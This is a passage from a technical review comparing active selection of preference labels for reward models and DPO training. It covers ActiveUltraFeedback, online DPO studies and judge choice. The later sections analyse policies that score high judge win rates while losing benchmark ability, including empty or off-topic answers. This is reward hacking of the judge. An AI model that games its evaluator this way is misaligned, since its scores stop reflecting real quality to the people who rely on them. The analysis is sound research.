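In that example the response was worthless, so best-of-N revealed little of the damage that training would do. If the response is excellent, best-of-N reveals little of the benefit of a reward model that scores it highly. The test could therefore understate or overstate the advantage of active selection, depending on which errors the selected labels correct.

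It also helps the reward model to be tested on responses similar to those it was trained on. Dwaracherla and colleagues selected their comparisons from 100 responses by Gemini Nano and tested on 100 more by the same model. When a policy is being trained, its responses become less like those in the early labelled comparisons, and the reward model has to stay accurate as they change.

Best-of-N results are therefore good evidence that active selection helps a reward model choose among a policy's ordinary responses, and probably that it would help with light training. They are weak evidence about longer training. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, for example, the reward models that did best at best-of-16 hardly improved the policy.

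### Selecting labels while the policy trains

Some of the same researchers later trained the policy as well. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. For each prompt, the current policy generated sixteen responses, and the method selected the pair whose predicted preference varied most across an ensemble of 100.

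With fewer than 20,000 labels, the resulting policy matched one trained by the usual offline method on 200,000. But this tenfold reduction reflects both online training and active selection, because the offline method collected all its labels on the starting policy's responses. The fairer test of selection is the comparison with a version that also trained online but chose two of the sixteen responses at random. Active selection reached higher win rates than random selection, although the paper shows this only as curves. Asghari and colleagues also extrapolate from fitted curves to project a thousandfold reduction in labels relative to offline training at a million labels.

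In earlier online methods, the win rate rose for a while during training and then collapsed, a problem that can't appear when best-of-N is used with a fixed policy. The training signal for a response was its predicted probability of winning minus one half, so a response with a probability of 0.8 got +0.3 and its rival got −0.3. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to every signal, and the collapse no longer occurred.

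Their selection rule is essentially infomax, which had performed worse when the policy was fixed. It may have succeeded here because the candidates came from the current policy. As the policy improves, it produces fewer poor responses, so the rule wastes fewer labels on them. This would fit Hu and colleagues' finding that robots learned faster from labels about their current behaviour.

The evidence on policy quality is large in scale but limited, because the same simulated annotator, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, supplied the labels and judged the policies. The study also doesn't compare the accuracy of the reward models, so it supports the claim that policy quality improved but not the claim that both measures did.

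### Some better scores without a clearly better evaluator

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) also trained policies in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, but the two measures didn't clearly agree. They asked GPT to score a small number of responses from 0 to 5 and trained a cheaper evaluator on those scores. The evaluator then rated the remaining responses, and the highest- and lowest-rated responses to each prompt became a training pair for DPO. With 1,700 GPT scores, this method produced about 15,000 pairs and improved the policy by more than one point on two of three benchmarks. Training directly on the GPT scores improved it by less than 0.1 points.

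The pool held four policy responses to each of 16,800 prompts. Active selection used a coreset rule, which selects items so that every item in the pool is close to a selected one. One version measured closeness by comparing prompts together with their responses, and the other by comparing prompts alone.

The next table shows the change from the starting policy, in percentage points, averaged over nine runs. Each cell lists the result for random selection first, then the response-based coreset, then the prompt-based one. AlpacaEval 2 scores are win rates, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, given with five worked examples or none.

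| GPT scores | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU, five examples | MMLU, no examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 0.61, 0.54, 0.70 | −0.83, −0.04, −0.90 | 0.19, 0.31, 0.02 |
| 1,200 | 1.42, 0.99, 0.85 | 0.62, 1.02, 0.79 | 0.35, 0.88, 0.35 |
| 1,700 | 1.18, 1.24, 1.33 | 1.00, 1.38, 1.26 | 0.10, −0.07, 0.54 |
| 4,800 | 0.86, 0.73, 0.82 | 1.20, 1.54, 1.54 | −0.23, 0.22, 0.45 |

The coreset rules beat random selection in seven of eight comparisons on MMLU with five examples, but in only three on AlpacaEval 2. Most of the differences are smaller than the standard deviation between runs, so the main evidence for active selection is the consistency of the MMLU results.

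Chen and colleagues expected the actively trained evaluators to have a lower validation loss, but found no clear pattern. They conclude that the benefit may come from something subtler than a better evaluator overall. Alternatively, the losses may not have been comparable. Each evaluator's validation set was a random part of its own selected data, and a rule that favours varied items probably produces a harder validation set.

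More labels didn't always help the policy. As the number of GPT scores increased from 1,200 to 4,800, random selection's gain on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 1.42 to 0.86, although the evaluator's validation accuracy kept rising. Chen and colleagues see this as a form of over-optimization and suspect that the noise in a weaker evaluator had protected the policy. On MMLU with five examples, the advantage of active selection depended on the starting policy. The weakest of the three starting policies they trained gained no more from active selection than from random selection, and sometimes less.

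## ActiveUltraFeedback: the same labels ranked differently by two measures

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the differences between selection methods were mostly smaller than the noise, but Melikidze and colleagues found much larger differences when they compared nine ways of choosing pairs. They trained both a reward model and a DPO policy on the labels from each method. Reward-model accuracy and policy quality rank most of the active methods similarly, but they rank one differently, and a simple heuristic comes first on one measure and last on the other.

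### From thirty responses to one pair

The main experiments use about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Thirty open-weight language models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answer every prompt. For each answer, the model receives a randomly chosen instruction to be helpful, truthful or honest, which adds some variety.

Thirty responses make 435 possible pairs, and the selection method picks one of them but doesn't choose the prompts. Datasets with the same label budget therefore differ only in which two responses they compare.

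The active methods use an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model. The average of the networks' predictions estimates a response's reward, and their standard deviation, multiplied by a constant, gives a plausible range around that estimate. After every 64 prompts, the judge, Qwen3 235B, labels the new pairs and the ensemble is retrained. The judge scores each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following, and the response with the higher average becomes the preferred one.

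The frozen model was already a strong reward model before labeling began. Selection therefore starts with much more information about preferences than the label count reflects, and it might work less well on a specialist subject that no existing reward model covers.

### The nine methods

Suppose a prompt has only four responses, with these plausible reward ranges:

- A: 2.6 to 3.4
- B: 2.4 to 3.2
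- C: −3.0 to 2.0
- D: −2.5 to −1.5

The last column of the next table shows which pair each active method would pick.

| Method | Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Any two responses | 2 | – |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random responses, with one of the other three | 4 | – |
| MaxMin | The best and worst of all thirty, according to the judge | 30 | – |
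| DeltaQwen | Always Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | – |
| InfoMax | The pair whose win probability is most uncertain | 2 | C, D |
| Double Thompson sampling (DTS) | Draw a reward for each response from its range and take the highest, then repeat for a second response | 2 | A, B |
| MaxMinLCB | The response with the best worst-case chance against any rival, with the rival most likely to beat it in that worst case | 2 | A, B |
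| Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) | The highest response in one random draw and the lowest in another | 2 | Usually A, D |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the highest plausible win probability | 2 | A, C |

InfoMax picks C and D because C's chance of beating D could be anywhere from 18% to 99%. DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on dueling bandits, where an algorithm looks for the best option by comparing two at a time, so they compare the two strongest candidates.

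Melikidze and colleagues developed DRTS and DeltaUCB, which are both designed to select pairs of responses that differ greatly in quality. DeltaUCB selects C rather than D as the weak response because C could be even worse.

### Gains on the two measures

All training runs started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which Malik and colleagues also used in their PPO runs. The policies were scored on school maths problems (GSM8K), instructions that a program can check (IFEval), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and win rate against a reference model (AlpacaEval 2). The reward models were scored on RewardBench 2, which is better at identifying bad reward models than at ranking good ones.

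The first row shows the starting model's scores, and the other rows show gains over it. The column without AlpacaEval 2 averages the other three benchmarks.

| Method | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Policy average | Without AlpacaEval 2 | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.468 | 0.083 | 0.506 | 0.646 | 0.290 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.055 | 0.047 | 0.130 | 0.316 | 0.137 | 0.077 | 0.100 |
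| DRTS | 0.055 | 0.050 | 0.143 | 0.259 | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.137 | 0.281 | 0.120 | 0.067 | 0.339 |
| MaxMin | 0.022 | −0.016 | 0.150 | 0.289 | 0.111 | 0.052 | 0.318 |
| Random | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.077 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.037 | −0.001 | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0.025 | 0.287 |
| DTS | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.013 | 0.037 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.224 |
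| InfoMax | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.027 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.230 |

DeltaQwen has the best policy and by far the worst reward model, which shows how far the two measures can diverge, although it isn't an active method and uses no labels. Across all nine methods, the rank correlation between the policy average and the reward-model score is 0.18, but it rises to 0.68 without DeltaQwen.

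Of the five active methods, only InfoMax beat random selection on one measure and lost to it on the other. Its reward model gained 0.297, compared with 0.278 for random selection, but its policy gained about a third as much as the policy from random selection. DRTS and DeltaUCB beat random selection on both measures, while DTS and MaxMinLCB lost to it on both.

The poor result for double Thompson sampling (DTS) is surprising, because it was the best method in Dwaracherla and colleagues' best-of-100 test, where all the responses came from one small model. In ActiveUltraFeedback, the two strongest of thirty responses are often both nearly perfect, so comparing them doesn't help much with telling good answers from bad ones.

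### How much of this is noise?

Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as significant if it is at least 0.02 on RewardBench 2 or 0.008 on the policy benchmarks. InfoMax scores 0.019 higher than random selection on the reward model, just below the threshold, but 0.030 lower on the policy average, nearly four times the threshold. These results suggest that InfoMax tied with random selection on the reward model and clearly lost to it on the policy.

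These thresholds are lenient. When the researchers ran DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds each, the policy average had a standard deviation of 0.006 for both methods. The difference between two runs therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.0085, and chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.008 roughly a third of the time. The reward-model scores varied more, with standard deviations of 0.025 for DRTS and 0.011 for DeltaUCB.

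The repeated runs also weaken the claim that the two new methods win on both measures:

| Method | Policy average, main result | Policy average, five seeds | Reward model, main result | Reward model, five seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.312 | 0.277 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.101 | 0.339 | 0.282 |

Random selection's single run scored 0.046 and 0.278. The policy advantage is therefore solid, but neither method's reward model is noticeably better than random selection's on the five-seed averages.

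Part of the drop may come from tuning. For each active method, Melikidze and colleagues tried twelve combinations of ensemble settings and kept the best-scoring one. The best of twelve noisy results is usually partly lucky, and random selection has no ensemble to tune. A project with paid annotators would also have to buy extra labels for each combination it tried, but here the judge had already scored every response.

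ActiveUltraFeedback chose the settings separately for the two measures, so an active method's policy and reward model may have trained on different pairs. The exception is InfoMax, whose best settings were the same for both measures. Its split result therefore comes from one set of labels, as does DeltaQwen's.

### The weight of AlpacaEval 2

The gains on AlpacaEval 2 are several times larger than those on the other benchmarks, partly because the starting model won only 8.3% of its comparisons. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for 58% of DeltaQwen's average gain. Without it, DRTS has a higher average gain than DeltaQwen, 0.083 compared with 0.077.

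That difference is below the threshold of 0.008, and DeltaQwen's original lead of 0.010 was just above it. The two are probably about equally good for DPO on these prompts. MaxMin loses more from the change, as its gain halves to 0.052. It also requires the judge to score all thirty responses to every prompt.

Removing AlpacaEval 2 doesn't rescue InfoMax, which still gains less than half as much as random selection.

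### Why a large gap might help DPO

DRTS, DeltaUCB and DeltaQwen all build on an idea from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes that a policy can improve by training on pairs in which neither response is better than what the policy already writes, as long as one is clearly better than the other. The policy learns a direction of improvement from the difference, and it can continue in that direction beyond the quality of the preferred response.

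A deliberately silly experiment shows the effect. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer on average. Geng and colleagues treated more sections as better and trained it in several ways:

| Training | Sections per answer afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Imitate answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, preferring 3 sections to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, preferring 2 sections to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, with 3 sections in both answers | 6.1 |

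Imitating weak examples made the model worse, while preferring them to even weaker ones pushed it far past both. (At 81 sections, nearly every word had become a heading, so continuing in the same direction isn't always an improvement.)

The same approach worked for general ability. Geng and colleagues took Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks, and trained it to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 3B to those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The 3B model scored 57.5, about the same as the policy before training, and the 1.5B model scored much lower, at 45.8. The trained policy reached 63.4. Training on the original Tulu 3 preference data, which came from much larger models and GPT-4o's judgments, gave 63.0.

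They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple linear classifier. Let $\alpha_0$ be the cosine similarity between the student's weights and the true weights, and let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the same for the two teachers whose answers serve as preferred and rejected. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one, and it helps if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \cdot \text{noise} > 0.$$

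The noise term measures how much the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's own errors. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, the similarities are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. The first term is then about 0.10, which is positive even though both teachers are less accurate than the student. In high-dimensional spaces, errors from unrelated sources are almost perpendicular, so the noise is usually small. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student.

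### The gaps in the selected pairs

The judge's scores show how large the differences were in each of Melikidze and colleagues' datasets:

| Method | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | 3.32 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 2.59 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 1.63 |
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.94 |
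| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.51 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.27 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.18 |

The four methods with gaps above 1.6 improved the policy by at least 0.111, and the five with gaps below 1 improved it by at most 0.046. Melikidze and colleagues' explanation is that a clear contrast gives a stronger learning signal than a comparison of two similar answers. Excellent preferred responses aren't enough, since DTS and MaxMinLCB had better ones than DRTS but improved the policy less.

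InfoMax ended up with weak responses on both sides of the preference pair. The large models almost always scored well, so the ensemble's predictions for them had low uncertainty. Smaller, older models were erratic, which made their quality hard to predict, so InfoMax kept selecting them.

A further experiment comes close to isolating the gap. Melikidze and colleagues kept DRTS as the selection method and changed which models wrote the responses:

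| Models in the pool | Policy average |
| --- | --- |
| All 30 | 0.112 |
| The 15 largest | 0.017 |
| The 15 smallest | 0.073 |
| The 5 largest and 5 smallest | 0.090 |

When DRTS had only strong models to choose from, it couldn't find a bad response and did worse than random selection from the full pool. It did far better with only weak models. Using ten models from among the strongest and weakest kept most of the gain and avoided the expense of generating thirty responses per prompt. Melikidze and colleagues suggest choosing which models to query as a next step.

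Gap size is only part of the explanation. Among the four methods with large gaps, DeltaQwen has the smallest gap and the highest policy average. Geng and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off at a gap of about 0.55 on a five-point scale, which random selection already exceeds here. That figure may not carry over because the two studies used different judges and benchmarks, but a plateau somewhere above 1 would fit both facts.

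Geng and colleagues also found that training on some pairs with a positive gap made the policy worse. These pairs preferred Qwen 2.5 72B over the 32B or 14B version, and both responses were much better than the policy's own. DPO can lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response, and Geng and colleagues suspect that here it taught the policy to avoid good behaviour. Something similar could be limiting DTS and MaxMinLCB, whose rejected responses average more than 4.5 out of 5.

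### Do reward models need variety instead?

Random selection gives a poor policy but a fairly good reward model, and DeltaQwen does the opposite. Melikidze and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than the quality gap for reward modelling. Random pairs cover all thirty models, while DeltaQwen always compares the same two.

A likely explanation is that DeltaQwen's reward model learns to recognise which model wrote a response. Every preferred response comes from Qwen3 32B, so any consistent stylistic difference between it and the 0.6B model predicts every label, even where the smaller model gave the better answer. These stylistic cues are little use on RewardBench 2, where the responses come from other sources. The DPO policy may suffer less, because imitating the style of a much better model tends to bring over some of its good habits.

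The evidence for variety depends heavily on DeltaQwen, though. In the main results, the three best reward models come from the three datasets with the largest gaps, so a large gap doesn't seem to hurt when the pairs are varied. DeltaQwen also has no judge, unlike the other datasets. A cleaner test would keep the gap constant and vary the number of models that supply the pairs. The experiment with smaller pools partly does this, but its results cover only the policies.

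### Other training algorithms

Melikidze and colleagues also trained policies with two alternatives to DPO. IPO aims to maximise the win rate against a fixed policy, and SimPO replaces DPO's comparison with a reference policy by a reward that corrects for response length. These are the average gains on the four benchmarks:

| Method | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |
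| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |
| MaxMin | 0.111 | 0.151 | 0.148 |
| Random | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.036 | 0.135 | 0.181 |
| DTS | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

DeltaQwen falls from first place to seventh with IPO and sixth with SimPO. Its SimPO score is slightly higher than its DPO score, but most of the other methods gained more from the switch to SimPO. DeltaQwen's higher score fits Geng and colleagues' finding that their approach also works with SimPO.

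Random selection improved far more than DeltaQwen did, scoring 0.166 with SimPO. That is higher than any method reached with DPO, so changing the algorithm helped more than changing the labels. DRTS still led random selection by 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO, but repeated runs with a single dataset had standard deviations of 0.011 and 0.015, so the SimPO lead could easily be noise. DeltaUCB led random selection by only 0.003 and 0.009.

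Much of this improvement is again on AlpacaEval 2. Averaged over the other three benchmarks, DRTS still scores highest with all three algorithms, and it beats random selection by 0.047 with DPO, 0.037 with IPO and 0.013 with SimPO.

Training with IPO on InfoMax's labels reduced the policy's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 0.758 to 0.001, so it could solve almost none of them. A reward model trained on labels from the same method appeared to work normally.

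### Other prompts and smaller budgets

The researchers repeated the DPO and reward-model tests on three larger prompt sets: Skywork (80,000), Skywork and UltraFeedback combined (140,000), and Tulu 3 (272,000). Each cell gives the policy average first, then the reward-model gain.

| Method | UltraFeedback | Skywork | Combined | Tulu 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.046, 0.278 | 0.033, 0.223 | 0.041, 0.269 | 0.052, 0.360 |
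| InfoMax | 0.016, 0.297 | 0.012, 0.244 | 0.015, 0.300 | 0.020, 0.306 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137, 0.100 | 0.149, 0.129 | 0.145, 0.153 | 0.124, 0.085 |
| DRTS | 0.127, 0.312 | 0.101, 0.256 | 0.088, 0.309 | 0.107, 0.348 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120, 0.339 | 0.095, 0.262 | 0.105, 0.292 | 0.114, 0.383 |

InfoMax produces a worse policy than random selection on all four prompt sets. Its reward model is better than random selection's by 0.021 on Skywork, just above the threshold, and by 0.031 on the combined prompts. These two leads make the reversal more believable than the UltraFeedback result alone does. But on Tulu 3 its reward model is 0.054 worse, so the lead isn't dependable.

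DeltaQwen's reversal is much more consistent across collections. It produces the worst reward model of all nine methods on every collection, but the best policy on all except Tulu 3, where MaxMin's policy was best with a gain of 0.138.

The original Skywork labels show a similar split. Skywork's creators designed the dataset for reward modelling, and it gave a reward-model gain of 0.377, more than any selection method achieved on those prompts, but a policy gain of only 0.044, less than a third of DeltaQwen's.

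Active selection also saves more labels when judged by policy quality than by reward-model accuracy. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB gave a better policy than 60,000 from random selection, the UltraFeedback heuristic or the bandit methods, a saving of at least five-sixths. The reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset without active selection, a saving of about a third.

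With IPO and SimPO, random selection scored high only on large datasets, while DRTS and DeltaUCB came close to their best scores with far fewer labels. Comparing the methods only at 60,000 labels would hide most of this advantage.

### Two uses of the labels, never joined

None of these policies were trained against the reward models scored on RewardBench 2, so the reversals show only that labels can suit one kind of training and not another. They don't show that InfoMax's reward model would train a bad policy with PPO, or that DeltaQwen's would train a good one. DeltaQwen's lead might well disappear in a pipeline that used its reward model, given how poorly that model scored.

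Melikidze and colleagues came closest to testing the two measures together when they were choosing their judge, before the main experiments. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, then the top model on RewardBench 2, scored 0.839 on the benchmark, and Qwen3 235B scored 0.744. But in early experiments, labels based on the Skywork model's scores produced significantly worse policies, so the team chose Qwen3 235B.

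## Online preference training, where the verdict depends on the judge

In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, other models wrote the responses and the policy only trained on them afterwards. In online DPO, the policy writes the responses itself and keeps training as the labels come in, so each comparison roughly reflects its current behavior. In an early online experiment, active selection raised the policy's win rate. In a larger one in 2026, it mostly brought no gain and sometimes a clear loss, but the result depended on the judge and on whether the measure was win rate or benchmark scores.

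### Looking for confident mistakes

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a policy in up to six rounds. In each round, they drew a few thousand prompts, and the current policy wrote two responses to each. A selection rule picked 128 of these pairs, GPT-4 labelled them, and DPO trained the policy on all the labels so far. Training restarted from the original policy each round, which is slow but makes the selection rules easier to compare.

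They tried two rules, separately and together. The entropy rule picks the prompts for which the policy's text is least predictable, estimated as the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over eight responses. (This adds up over every word, so prompts that get long answers tend to score higher.) The preference-certainty rule picks the pairs with the largest value of

$$|\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)|,$$

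where $\hat r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the DPO policy's implicit reward.

Selecting pairs whose order the policy already predicts with confidence can help by finding the predictions that are wrong. These mistakes get large updates because DPO multiplies each pair's update by $\sigma(\hat r(x,y^-) - \hat r(x,y^+))$. If the implicit reward gap is 3, this weight is 0.05 when the policy has the order right and 0.95 when it has the order wrong, while a tied pair always gets 0.5. If half the confident predictions are wrong, their average weight is 0.50, the same as for ties. If only a tenth are wrong, it drops to 0.14. In the first round the rule can't help, because the policy still equals the reference policy and every implicit reward is zero.

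The tasks were to continue film reviews in a positive tone and to summarize Reddit posts, with policies of about 0.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the reviews with the original policy's and the summaries with ones that people had written. These are the win rates in per cent, averaged over nine runs:

| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Certainty | Both rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
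| Reviews | 128 | 67 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Reviews | 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Reviews | 512 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| Reviews | 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| Summaries | 128 | 51 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| Summaries | 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Summaries | 384 | 55 | 56 | 58 | 59 |
| Summaries | 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

Selecting by entropy alone helped little. The certainty rule's six-point lead at 256 review labels is more than six standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its four-point lead at 512 summary labels is nearly three standard errors. Muldrew and colleagues also checked the selected pairs and found that the certainty rule had picked out many confident mistakes.

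They chose GPT-4 as the judge partly because it was consistent. When they asked it twice about the same 50 pairs, it gave the same answer more than 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 also supplied the training labels, and they didn't test whether the policies had lost any other ability.

### Scores without generated text

A DPO policy implies a reward for every response, so researchers can also test it as a reward model on existing comparisons. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025) tested their language models only this way in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*. Their scores measure errors in predicting preferences, not the quality of the policies' responses.

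ADPO and ADPO+ choose preference pairs by applying D-optimality to the policy's last layer. For a simplified kind of policy, the largest error in its implicit reward gaps provably shrinks roughly as $d/\sqrt n$, for $n$ labels and $d$ features. Both methods were tested on Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3, using 5,000 prompts with two stored responses each. ADPO chooses pairs using only the labels it has collected so far. ADPO+ uses all 5,000 labels to choose which ones to train on, so it saves computation but no labelling.

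ADPO+ was clearly best on log-likelihood and on the margin, the average implicit reward gap in favour of the preferred response. ADPO, the version that could save labels, was among the best three of five methods at larger budgets. The other methods included random selection and Muldrew and colleagues' certainty rule. The ranking was least clear on accuracy, which Kveton and colleagues attribute to many pairs being of similar quality.

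They define these scores as averages over all 5,000 pairs, including those used for training. At the largest budget, 4,096 labels, the training pairs make up 82% of the test. The scores therefore partly reflect how well the policy fitted its training data.

A larger margin also doesn't guarantee better text. Suppose DPO lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 1 and the rejected response by 3. The margin on that pair grows by $2\beta$, but the policy is now less likely to write either response, and the probability has moved to other responses that nobody has looked at.

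### A larger test with several judges

Oh and colleagues used newer models in a loop with the same steps as Muldrew and colleagues', but their policy writes several responses to each prompt and trains for 625 steps without starting over. Their active method, which is close to the earlier combined rule, uses entropy to pick prompts and the implicit reward gap to pick pairs.

The policies were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, each first fine-tuned on the preferred responses in the dataset. The judges ranged from weak to strong:

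- a small reward model based on DeBERTa, included as a deliberately weak judge;
- Beaver-7B, a reward model from work on safety training;
- Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a strong open reward model;
- GPT-5 and its smaller versions, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano.

Oh and colleagues measured the win rate against the fine-tuned starting policy and the change in average accuracy on seven benchmarks of common sense, science and reading. The results below are averages and standard deviations over three seeds on the harmlessness prompts, with win rates in per cent and benchmark changes in percentage points.

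| Judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmarks, random | Benchmarks, active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | Llama | 73.7 ± 38.7 | 96.5 ± 0.3 | −11.54 ± 16.03 | −0.88 ± 0.95 |
| DeBERTa | Qwen3 | 97.9 ± 1.3 | 96.7 ± 1.4 | −5.33 ± 1.50 | −2.07 ± 0.87 |
| DeBERTa | Gemma | 78.9 ± 32.3 | 97.4 ± 0.4 | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |
| Beaver | Llama | 86.3 ± 12.4 | 87.5 ± 6.7 | −1.25 ± 1.61 | −0.37 ± 0.69 |
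| Beaver | Qwen3 | 60.2 ± 4.9 | 60.5 ± 6.0 | 0.02 ± 0.85 | −0.58 ± 0.21 |
| Beaver | Gemma | 54.9 ± 19.9 | 75.9 ± 20.2 | −9.55 ± 15.90 | 0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Skywork | Llama | 77.1 ± 2.8 | 72.7 ± 2.2 | 0.20 ± 0.12 | −0.78 ± 0.44 |
| Skywork | Qwen3 | 60.9 ± 3.2 | 61.5 ± 1.7 | 1.18 ± 0.14 | 0.29 ± 0.84 |
| Skywork | Gemma | 73.6 ± 2.9 | 72.7 ± 1.0 | 0.30 ± 0.56 | 0.23 ± 0.37 |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama | 85.5 ± 2.9 | 78.5 ± 5.2 | 0.06 ± 0.24 | 1.18 ± 0.15 |
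| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 | 0.48 ± 0.30 | 0.71 ± 0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma | 68.5 ± 2.2 | 65.1 ± 3.1 | 0.33 ± 0.10 | 0.79 ± 0.05 |

They ran another 15 combinations of judge and policy on helpfulness and UltraFeedback prompts. Across all 27 combinations, active selection had a higher average win rate than random selection in 10 and a better benchmark change in 16. It did better on both measures in only six, and in five of those the policies trained with random selection had lost more than nine points on the benchmarks.

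### High win rates and lost ability

Oh and colleagues report win rates often above 90% with DeBERTa as the judge, alongside benchmark losses of more than 10 points. Some of these policies no longer answered the question. When asked what naphthalene does, a Llama policy replied with a remark about whether an election had been rigged.

The averages suggest, however, that DeBERTa also gave the failed run a low win rate. For Llama with random selection, the win rate was 73.7% with a standard deviation of 38.7. Since no run can win more than 100%, that spread is only possible if the worst of the three runs won about 29% and the other two won more than 90%. The run with the low win rate was probably the one whose benchmark scores collapsed.

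Qwen3 is the clearer example of a model getting worse despite a high win rate. With random selection, it won 97.9% of its comparisons, but its score fell by 5.33 points. Both figures have small standard deviations, so all three runs must have got noticeably worse while winning nearly all their comparisons.

When Gemma was trained with Beaver, the average length of 16 responses sampled at intervals during training fell from 206 characters at the start to 59 after 200 steps. By step 500 all 16 responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%.

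### Single runs behind the averages

Random selection's loss of 9.55 ± 15.90 points for Gemma with Beaver looks like a large average decline, but three runs that all declined by similar amounts would not vary that much. Suppose two runs changed by the same amount and the third collapsed. The standard deviation of three such numbers is the difference between them divided by $\sqrt 3$, so the third run ended $15.90 \times 1.73 \approx 27.5$ points below the others. For the average to be −9.55, the first two must have changed by −0.4 and the third by about −28. (The two good runs needn't have been identical, but the worst one still comes out at about −28 unless another run gained far more than any average in the study.)

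With active selection, the change was 0.06 ± 0.36, so all three runs were within about 0.4 points of their average. The evidence that active selection prevents collapse is therefore that one of three runs collapsed without it and none of three collapsed with it, which could easily be luck.

The other results add little to the case. Nine of the study's 54 average benchmark changes show the same pattern, and each is consistent with a single run losing 26 to 31 points. Six come from random selection and three from active selection, and a difference of 6 runs in 81 against 3 in 81 could easily be due to chance. With Llama on UltraFeedback prompts and DeBERTa as the judge, active selection collapsed (−9.42 ± 18.90), while random selection gained 1.11 ± 0.57.

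Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce variance when training is fragile, but they also conclude that it doesn't do so significantly better than random selection. The second statement fits the full set of results better. Running more seeds in the fragile settings would help test this.

### Fewer wins, slightly higher benchmark scores

The GPT-5-mini results on harmlessness don't have this problem, because the runs agree closely. With all three policies, random selection had a higher win rate than active selection, by 7.0, 18.7 and 3.4 points, but active selection had the better benchmark change, by 1.12, 0.23 and 0.46 points.

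Oh and colleagues call this a trade-off in which neither method dominates. That is reasonable for Llama but unconvincing for Qwen3, where an 18.7-point higher win rate seems worth more than 0.23 points on the benchmarks. Neither method reduced ability here either, since all six averages went up.

The trade-off might also come from comparing the policies after the same number of steps. If benchmark scores rise slightly and then fall as the policy moves away from its starting point, a method that changes the policy more slowly would end with fewer wins and higher benchmark scores, regardless of the quality of its labels. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy would distinguish the two explanations.

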